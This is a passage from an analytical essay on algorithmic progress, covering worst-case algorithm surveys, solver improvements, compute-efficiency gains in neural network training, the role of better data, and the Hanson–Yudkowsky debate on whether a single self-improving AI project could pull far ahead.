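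There is also some evidence that researchers' attention moved elsewhere. *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (Tontici, 2024) found that since the 1980s, more problems have had improvements in parallel algorithms, which divide work among several processors, than in sequential ones. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the easy ideas ran out. All these figures predate AI-generated advances such as the faster matrix multiplication in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), so the slowdown may not last.

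### Steps on paper and time on a machine

Leaving out constant factors is risky if algorithms with better growth rates tend to have worse constants. An algorithm that takes 100n steps beats one that takes n² steps only when n is above 100.

To check the effect of constant factors, Sherry and Thompson counted the steps in the published descriptions of the algorithms. Counting sort, for example, goes through its list four times, so they counted 4n steps instead of n. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families. At an input size of a million, including the constants barely changed the improvements.

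This is reassuring for the families they could check, but the other 35 percent are more worrying, because a complicated algorithm is both harder to count and more likely to have a large constant. Matrix multiplication is the best-known case. Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or of its successors, whose constants are enormous. OpenAI's new SAT algorithm is a more extreme case. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

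Running time depends on memory speed as well as the number of steps, because processors often spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory speed has grown by only about 3 percent a year since 2000. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey for memory use, expanding the list to 118 families. Nearly 80 percent had seen no improvement in memory use since their first algorithm. Many of those had little room to improve, since 84 percent of all the families now need working memory at most proportional to the size of the input. In 17 percent of families, programmers now have to choose between an algorithm that takes fewer steps and one that needs less memory.

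### Why SAT and MILP solvers would hardly register

SAT and integer programming are not among the 113 families. If they had been, Sherry and Thompson would probably have put both in the group with little or no progress, even though solvers for both have improved greatly in practice.

One reason is that they measured the worst case, meaning the hardest possible input of each size. Clause learning helps greatly on formulas that describe chips, but solvers that use it still take exponential time on some other formulas. The worst-case growth rate depends only on those harder formulas. Likewise, a cutting plane or presolve rule that makes most factory schedules easy leaves the worst case as bad as before.

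The travelling salesman problem, which is on the list, shows how wide the gap between worst-case estimates and practice can be. Sherry and Thompson note that exponential growth often makes such problems infeasible at n = 100, yet Li and colleagues cite an exact solution for 85,900 stops. That solution took 136 years of processor time and analysis specific to that instance, but a worst-case estimate would have ruled it out.

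Faster versions of the same method don't count either. The 43,500-fold speedup of CPLEX, for example, came from better versions of the simplex method. Such improvements usually leave the growth rate unchanged, in which case the measured progress is zero.

Finally, Sherry and Thompson count any move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the steps from 2ⁿ to 1.3ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, the steps fall from about 10³⁰¹ to 10¹¹⁴, which is still far too many to run, so counting the gain as zero is sensible at that size. But with 60 variables, the steps fall from about 10¹⁸ to about 7 million, which cuts the computing time from decades to a fraction of a second.

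The finding that nearly half of the families didn't improve therefore concerns worst-case guarantees and doesn't mean that half of all software didn't improve. The survey is better evidence that progress is uneven than of how fast practical programs improve.

### Approximate answers

Sherry and Thompson also left out algorithms that give approximate answers, which can be far faster than exact ones. Li and colleagues describe a method for the travelling salesman problem that takes about n³ steps for n stops and finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. It can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

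Li and colleagues looked for approximation algorithms across the 118 problems. Only about 20 percent of the problems had gained a better growth rate from approximation. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems had a polynomial-time approximation. When the researchers converted growth rates into speedups for inputs of a thousand to a billion items, 85 to 90 percent of the problems had no noticeable gain over the best exact algorithm, while several had gains of more than 1,000 percent a year. Very few were in between, so progress from approximation is about as uneven as progress in exact algorithms.

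They suggest that the same limits could apply to neural networks, which also produce approximate answers. If textbook problems are representative, many tasks may have no fast and reliable approximation. But they counted only algorithms with a known limit on their error. Stockfish has no such guarantee for its moves, and neither do many of the heuristics in MILP solvers. Their results therefore give us much more reason to doubt that AI systems will come with guarantees across most problems than to doubt that the systems will usually work.

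## Efficiency gains in training neural networks

Nobody can tell from the description of a neural network how many steps it will need to reach a given accuracy, so the growth rates that Sherry and Thompson compared don't help with machine learning. Researchers have to train the networks and count the arithmetic operations instead.

Researchers usually express progress as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an improvement cuts the training computation needed for a given performance. AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, has the correct label among its top five predictions for 79 percent of ImageNet's test photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, reaches the same accuracy with 1/22 as many passes through the training photographs and half as much computation per pass, so its compute-equivalent gain over AlexNet is 22 × 2, or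 44.

Some improvements yield about the same gain at any training budget. Others, called scale-dependent improvements, yield gains that vary with the budget.

### Estimates from published results

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports the 44-fold gain, which means that the required computation halved about every 16 months. The figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes over the training data, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

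Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to the published results of many image classifiers. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The estimate depended heavily on the target accuracy. They put the halving time at 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy (counting only the first guess) and at less than one month for 88 percent. Older networks might need an almost unlimited amount of computation to reach 88 percent, so a demanding target makes nearly all the progress look algorithmic.

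*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies a similar method to 231 language models and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because none of its data directly show a gain that large.

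The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has objected that this assumption could badly bias the result. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an overview by one of the original researchers, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) counted the samples, or individual steps of experience, that programs needed to reach a fixed score. For Atari video games, the number halved every 10 to 18 months. For controlling simulated bodies, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact data about the simulation and every 4 to 9 months when it had only images.

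Using fewer samples doesn't necessarily reduce computation. A program can often learn from fewer samples by using a larger network or training on each sample several times, but both take more computation. Some of the progress in sample efficiency also came from researchers paying more attention to the problem. Two of the most sample-efficient Atari results of 2019 essentially used a 2017 algorithm with different settings.

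### Replacing one part at a time

These studies compare systems that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show which inventions mattered. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain.

One study started with a small, modern Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced one part at a time with an older version. After each replacement, the study trained the network again and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

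| Part | What it does | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Keeps signals inside the network in a steady range | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Adjusts the network after each batch of examples | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Transforms signals between layers | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
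| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments over time | Cosine | Several alternatives | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency on its own, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains in the table. When Gundlach and colleagues put older versions of four parts into the same network, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but they measured only a 1.33-fold difference. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before Transformers arrived in 2017. Multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the two measured figures to 2.7 and 5.9, both still below the predictions.

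Their explanation is that an old part works worse in a modern network than it did in the networks of its time, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Testing parts one at a time therefore makes each invention look more valuable than it was.

Some inventions were too hard to test in such small networks, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

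### A lead that grows with computation

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, whose effect is small in small experiments. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each type:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

C is the training computation, A is a constant, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a, which was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as computation increases. Ten times as much computation reduces that part by about 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM.

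This small difference compounds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the amounts of computation used for training in 2017, the factor was about 77. On the fitted curves, this factor slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computation.

The other parts didn't behave this way. The Transformer with four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from updating those parts as independent of scale.

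The second scale-dependent improvement they identified was a change in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on model size. With ten times the budget, the model would grow about 5.4-fold and the text only 1.9-fold. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that both should grow equally, by about 3.2-fold each. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way, and the new rule is named after it.

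At small budgets the two rules lead to similar results. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gain of about a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, the typical budget they assume for 2023. These figures assume that developers had followed the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

Extrapolating everything to that 2023 budget gives the following total.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in orders of magnitude |
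|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenization, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

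Developers with small compute budgets gained much less. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade or so of algorithmic progress may have amounted to only a factor of 20. Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in performance about every two years, would give a factor of 32 in ten years. Algorithmic progress has therefore been uneven even within language modelling.

### Why the baseline matters

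Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress hard to state. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the training compute, which grows about fourfold each time, as it has for notable models. By the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, the gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, while the gain over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, would stay at a factor of 2. The starting gain of 1,000 in the table is hypothetical.

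| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 4,330 times as much computation to match the last model. But nobody invented anything in those three years, so the growth in the middle column comes entirely from larger budgets. A software-only feedback loop could not sustain this kind of progress, just as it could not sustain the progress of chess engines that only adapt to bigger computers.

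*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues on these grounds that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects how researchers measured it. Its author guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction, amount to a factor of about 10, or about 30 percent a year. The author claims no expertise in training language models, and the estimate relies heavily on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

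### Weaknesses of the small experiments

The largest model in those experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The curves fit the measurements well, but the 2023 estimate extends them across roughly five orders of magnitude in computation, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure.

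That range includes 22,000, so the experiments don't clearly contradict the earlier estimate. They are stronger evidence of where the gain came from than of its size, because the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of it in every variation.

Poor tuning can also make an older method look worse than it is in these comparisons. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published very little about large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between them. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up Transformers trained with the older optimizer and large batches.

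The experiments also leave out several kinds of progress. Some inventions, such as FlashAttention, speed up training without reducing the number of operations. Others make training less likely to fail. Gundlach and colleagues used a single collection of text throughout, so they could not measure gains from better data.

### Better data

Data may have been the larger source of progress in recent years. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model family, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to training data. Llama 2's data was mainly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering text that developers had generated to teach the skills benchmarks test. Millidge suspects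 that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008.

Millidge based this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment to check it. Patel and Han (2026) later ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10^19 operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

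Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7, while switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0. The 2019 data, OpenWebText, contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 data, UltraFineWeb, came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, but their yearly figures suggest some overlap. Changing both at once gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12.0 would give 44-fold. As in the experiments with Transformer parts, multiplying separate gains seems to overstate the combined gain.

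The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not apply directly to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully selected training data. Large models need so much text that strict filtering could leave them with too little. Many recipe changes were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, and experiments at 10^19 operations cannot measure that benefit.

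How datasets rank also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText in these tests. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English. The order might be different on a coding test, so "better data" partly means data that resemble the test.

Another check compares the training costs of two finished models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, cost $73. The essay splits this 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. The split is a guess, unlike the measured total, but it also makes data the largest factor.

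Efficiency estimates can also omit the computation used to produce training data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training computation. That apparent gain of more than 30-fold excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the computation needed for an existing ability, but it can't by itself make the best models more capable.

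If much of the progress comes from data, a shortage of good data could slow it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### Benchmark scores and reasoning training

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results rather than loss, which lets them include newer models and at least some of the gains from training after the initial stage. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. To separate software from computation, they then proceeded as follows:

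1. They looked at families of models that differ in size but share the same data and methods. In three generations of Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units when training computation grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
2. They subtracted this effect of computation from the progress of the best models. Capability still rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. They converted the remainder into computation. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

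The division in the last step makes the result very sensitive to the first number. The gain is about 5× a year with the slope from the original Llama models, about 4× with Llama 2, and about 20× with Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Their full range is 1× to 50×, so they can't rule out that there was no progress by this measure. They also assume that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

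Since about April 2024, capability has risen at nearly twice the earlier rate. Ho and colleagues link this to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these models appeared several months after the estimated turning point, so the timing matches only loosely.

Epoch AI estimates that moving from conventional to early reasoning models was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training computation on mathematics and science benchmarks. That exceeds the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han measured from six years of changes to the initial training recipe. But reasoning models write much longer answers, so some of the computation moves from training to every later use. The estimate also comes from subjects where reasoning training works particularly well, and the gain on other tasks may be smaller. Epoch AI knows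 of no reliable estimate of how much reasoning training improves each year.

### Comparing vision, language and reinforcement learning

Converting the yearly gains into halving times puts the estimates side by side.

| Study | Domain | Halving time (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Vision | 16 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision | 9 | 4–25 |
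| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language | 8 | 5–14 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language | 11 | 9–15 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 5 | 2 to no progress |
| Patel and Han | Language | 18 | 17–21 |
| Dorner | Reinforcement learning (samples) | – | 4–24 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Gundlach and colleagues' range comes from varying the exponents, Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation, and Dorner's covers different tasks.

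The two most similar studies, Erdil and Besiroglu's and *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate nine months for vision and eight for language. This difference is far smaller than the measurement error, since the range for vision contains the whole range for language. Estimates for language alone vary much more, from 5 to 18 months, partly because the studies differed in what they measured, such as whether they counted better data and how large the models were.

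Reinforcement learning can't be ranked against the others, because fewer samples may simply mean more computation per sample.

One comparison suggests a large difference between domains, but it is weak evidence about the usual pace of progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that the computation needed for a fixed quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months, compared with every 16 months for image recognition. The translation figure compares just two systems, one from before the Transformer and one that introduced it, so it covers a period that included the largest invention in the field.

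The data therefore do not establish whether the three domains improve at the same rate. The ranges for vision and language are wide enough that one halving time could be up to five times the other. All three are popular, well-funded fields in which researchers agree that progress has been large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* chose its tasks partly for those reasons, and warns that the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, including some kinds of reasoning.

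## Why some improvements spread and others stay in one domain

An advance in training image classifiers often helps language models too, because both are neural networks, but a better presolve rule for factory planning doesn't help chess programs. To explain the uneven record, we need to know why some domains gain more than others and why only some gains spread to other domains.

### Five causes of uneven progress

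Some problems have little room left for improvement. At least half of the best textbook algorithms already match a proven limit on their growth rate. Set cover is the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together include every item, such as the fewest fire stations that can reach every street. Li and colleagues report that the exact algorithms take exponential time, but that about n² steps are enough if the answer may be up to log n times larger than necessary. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a much better ratio, and there is a proof that none exists if an unproven assumption holds. But room for improvement doesn't guarantee progress. No theorem rules out solving the MILP instance dano3mip, yet it was still unsolved in June 2026, after more than two decades of better solvers.

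Problems also differ in how much structure an algorithm can exploit. Clause learning exploits the separate components of chip designs, and a single presolve rule can make an intractable MILP easy if the MILP contains the pattern the rule applies to. Random SAT formulas have no separate components, yet in Grace's data their 75th-percentile solving times fell at least as fast as those of industrial formulas. Developers may instead have learned to exploit the statistical similarities among random formulas generated from the same recipe.

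A clear score helps because developers can quickly test a change and keep it if it works, as Stockfish's developers do with thousands of fast games. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarks, which are shared tests with a numerical score, helped large neural networks become dominant. It also argues that the focus on ever-larger networks has held back work on explaining what AI systems do and reducing their environmental impact.

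Li and colleagues found no approximation algorithms for 60 of their 118 textbook problems. One reason they give is that many of these problems have yes-or-no answers, so there is no obvious way to score an answer as nearly right. A clear score does not guarantee progress, though. Go's results are as clear as those of chess, but before neural networks, Go programs needed large handicaps to beat strong teenagers.

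The other reason Li and colleagues give is that too few researchers were interested. More research effort should produce more improvements, but this is hard to test because success also attracts researchers. The 2023 SAT competition comes close to a test, since several teams concentrated on combinatorial puzzles that year. The winner beat the 2021 Kissat on the new instances but not on the 2022 instances.

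Effort can't explain everything, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) that the effort put into chess programming is tiny compared with Intel's spending on better chips. But he argues that a chess player would still do better with new software on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old software on a new one.

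Finally, better hardware can make an old idea usable. Neural networks were decades old when AlexNet succeeded in 2012. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scorecard of predictions about AI, attributes that success mainly to running the network on GPUs, which allowed it to be much larger and still train in a week. To test this kind of explanation, one can run the new method on old hardware and see whether its advantage disappears. At 1990s speeds, Leela Chess Zero was weaker than Stockfish 8, so its method needed newer hardware, but Stockfish 8 kept its lead over older engines. Kadane's 1982 method for the maximum subarray problem would also have been useful on any earlier computer.

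No study has varied one of these causes while holding the other four fixed, so nobody knows how much of the unevenness each explains. The causes also tend to occur together in successful fields. Chess, for example, has a clear score, cheap tests, enthusiastic programmers and plenty of room for improvement.

### Why software and hardware gains are often similar in size

In 2013, shortly before Grace published her report, the economist Robin Hanson asked why software and hardware had improved at such similar rates. From an early draft of her report and a few other examples, he judged the two rates to be well within a factor of two of each other. The similarity was odd because huge companies with expensive factories make faster chips, while better algorithms seemed to come mostly from many small groups working on their own problems.

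Hanson considered several reasons why hardware and algorithms might improve at similar rates. Both are digital, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Better programming tools might speed up both, but people in the two fields rarely give them much of the credit. He found it more plausible that hardware drives software progress, because programmers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to try them all. He soon added that programmers might already know of better algorithms whose fixed computing overhead is too high for existing machines.

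If hardware drives algorithmic progress, self-improving software is less likely to make huge gains on fixed hardware. Hanson drew this conclusion and also suggested that research money would be better spent on hardware than on algorithms.

The speed of a single processor was no longer rising as fast as it had, but the number of processors working in parallel was still growing quickly. He therefore predicted that progress in serial algorithms, which carry out one step after another, would slow down, while parallel algorithms would keep improving at their earlier pace.

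The evidence since then is mixed. On textbook problems, the timing of algorithmic progress doesn't match that of hardware progress. Li and colleagues report that progress in exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s and progress in parallel algorithms in the 1980s. Progress in serial algorithms therefore slowed long before progress in serial hardware did, and progress in parallel algorithms slowed while parallel hardware was still improving. However, these counts mostly measure improvements in how running time grows with problem size. Tontici found that most parallel algorithms don't improve that growth rate at all, so the counts are a poor guide to practical speed.

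Linear programming fits the prediction well, since progress slowed after 2004 and picked up again with methods for GPUs. Neural networks, which run well on parallel hardware, also fit. Chess doesn't fit, because engines running on a single core improved much faster than the cores did.

The prediction also doesn't follow if hardware matters because it lets programmers try more ideas, since parallel computers should then speed up work on serial programs too. In chess, for example, Stockfish's developers can test a thousand changes at once on a thousand volunteers' computers, even if each test game uses only one core. Serial progress has to slow down only if new algorithms need faster serial hardware to be worth using, which is Hanson's second explanation.

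The coincidence between software and hardware gains is also less exact than it seemed in 2013. Computing Community Consortium (2024) again gives examples of software keeping up with or beating hardware, in calculations of electric fields and in fusion simulations. But people may remember such examples because the software gains were impressive, a bias Grace warned about in physics. In the broader textbook survey, the median algorithm family improved about a fifth as much as hardware, measured in orders of magnitude, for inputs of a thousand items, half as much for a million and nearly as much for a billion. Individual families vary far more.

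These figures suggest a simpler link between hardware and software progress. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size has a larger advantage on larger inputs, and people with faster computers tend to work on larger inputs. So the measured software gain can rise along with hardware even if nobody improves the algorithm.

### Three routes from one domain to another

Some gains spread because different programs share a component. Many LP solvers spend much of their time on sparse systems of equations, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. Programs that simulate heat flowing through an engine do too, because each point exchanges heat only with its neighbours. In one estimate that Hanson collected, 25 years of progress on such systems brought a 10,000-fold gain from hardware and a million-fold gain from software. A faster method for sparse equations can help both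 planners and engineers.

MILP solvers use LP solvers, so a faster LP method can save time at every node of the search tree. This probably helped on the instance air05, which became much faster to solve even though its tree did not shrink.

A faster component helps little if it takes up only a small part of a program's running time. Improvements made for one use may also not help with others. For example, MaxSAT programs gained almost nothing from several years of better SAT solvers, probably because developers had tuned those solvers for single runs rather than for the repeated calls on similar formulas that MaxSAT programs make.

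A general method can spread to more domains than a component because people can rebuild it for a new kind of data. The Transformer is the clearest case. It repeatedly updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from the other tokens, and it learns during training which ones matter. The tokens don't have to be words. Researchers applied the Transformer to images by cutting each picture into small patches and treating the patches as tokens. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting protein shapes, used the same kind of mixing on the amino acid chains that make up proteins.

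According to the scorecard, a real improvement to the Transformer would now help with speech, text and images. Sharing a method removes much of the work of entering a new domain, but not all of it. A language model can't predict protein shapes just because it shares a method with AlphaFold 2. To build AlphaFold 2, DeepMind also had to supply data on known proteins, design layers that reflect the geometry of molecules and train a new network.

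Improvements also spread in a third way, through better tools for researchers. CUDA, a programming system made by the chip company Nvidia, lets programmers use GPUs for calculations other than graphics. AlexNet was trained using CUDA, and cuPDLPx, an otherwise almost unrelated program, later used it for linear programming.

Improvements can also spread through chip design. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that some Intel processors had more than two billion transistors, far too many to design without software. Engineers check such designs with SAT solvers, so a better solver can contribute to faster chips, which speed up programs unrelated to logic. Nobody seems to have measured this contribution, and it takes years to pass through design and manufacturing.

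Approximation is a general method, but it often fails to transfer. Li and colleagues found that for three quarters of the problems with approximation algorithms, users can make the error as small as they like if they accept a longer running time. But only 28 of the 118 problems remained after they excluded those with no approximation algorithm and those whose algorithms lacked a proper analysis or solved the wrong version of the problem. Approximation works only when an answer can be nearly right, and for some problems, such as set cover, even nearly right answers are hard to find.

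General methods matter most to the takeoff argument's claim that progress will be broad, because they can improve many kinds of intellectual work at once. That claim depends largely on whether AI research keeps finding methods as widely useful as the Transformer.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on general insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. They argued about it on a shared blog in 2008 and at a live debate in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local intelligence explosion, in which one AI system improves itself until it has such a lead.

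According to *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), the crux is "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. A big insight could help an AI find the next one sooner, and a few in a row might put it out of reach of competitors who lack them. If progress instead consists of thousands of small improvements, each useful for particular tasks, no single project is likely to find most of them first.

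Yudkowsky expected a few insights to matter most. According to the scorecard, he put the number needed to reach superhuman AI at about ten, and perhaps as few as one or two. His main evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* comes from evolution:

1. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but size alone can't explain the difference in ability. If it could, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly.
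2. Most of the difference must therefore come from better mental "algorithms".
3. Evolution found these by random mutation and selection, without foresight, and the fossil record shows no sign that each further improvement took much longer to find.
4. An AI that understands its own design should be able to find improvements much faster than evolution did, and can use each one in its search for the next.

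He expected "returns on cognitive algorithms to dominate returns on speed". Ten chimpanzees can't do the work of one human scientist, and he thought more or faster minds of the same quality would likewise matter less than better minds.

Hanson instead attributed the human advantage to language, which let people accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next. He argued that culture brings small benefits until it passes a threshold, so a modest change in the brain could have had enormous consequences without being a deep insight into intelligence. He also cited research on innovation in general, which finds that "most value comes from many small innovations". Since intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, he saw no reason for it to be an exception.

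Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore had different expectations about domain-specific systems. Yudkowsky accepted that a specialised program such as Deep Blue could beat people at chess, but doubted that AI could match human researchers in biology "without a whole mind and architecture standing behind it". He thought a system with such a mind could learn many other jobs too. Hanson expected broad ability to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", meaning a great deal of specific knowledge and hardware, and only a little from general insights into design.

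The record since then favours Yudkowsky on breadth. Language models use one fairly simple design for an enormous range of tasks, rather than a separate module for each. Hanson (2022), in *Foom Update*, acknowledged the new systems' "impressive performance on an impressively wide range of tasks". Yudkowsky has said that they generalised even more, and with simpler designs, than he had argued. The scorecard gives him less credit for this because he had clearly predicted that human-level AI would be broad, but not that its design would be simple.

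*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes an AI that solves protein structure prediction after a long series of self-improvements. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, and it was a specialised program that did not improve itself. This shows that a narrow system can go further in science than Yudkowsky's scenario suggests, though it does not refute his claim about biology research as a whole, which involves much more than one prediction task.

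Hanson did better than Yudkowsky at predicting what general systems would need. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. According to the scorecard, the computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and this growth was nearly always essential to their progress. Language models also depend on huge amounts of human writing, which is close to what Hanson meant by content. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed people at Go without any human games, as evidence that such content matters little. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools.

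Neither of them is clearly right about the number of insights. Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like to see more examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, which could change his view of intelligence. The Transformer is a strong candidate, as Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they measured in language models to it. But it performs only slightly better than older networks without a lot of computation, and much of the other progress came from better data and many minor changes. One large insight therefore mattered a great deal, but only together with the hardware and content that Hanson emphasised.

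Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI projects could use each other's improvements. Yudkowsky thought AI designs were too different for this. Hanson predicted that designs would converge as the technology matured, and most leading models now use some form of Transformer. By 2013, Yudkowsky had already become less sure of his position, because open-source chess engines had sped up progress by letting programmers share improvements.

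Sharing what a model has learned is harder than sharing its design. The scorecard also favors Hanson on this point, noting that developers adapt trained networks to new tasks and can sometimes merge two versions of the same model by averaging their weights. A commenter objected that two separately trained language models still can't exchange knowledge directly, except when one trains on the other's output. That seems fair, though distillation shows that training on output can transfer a lot.

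In 2022, Hanson said another reason to doubt a foom was that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That is no longer true, since AI systems now do a substantial share of Anthropic's research and development. But they do this work in a large company with enormous computing resources, using methods that its competitors largely share. This is very different from the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky had imagined.

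## How evenly AI models improve across kinds of work

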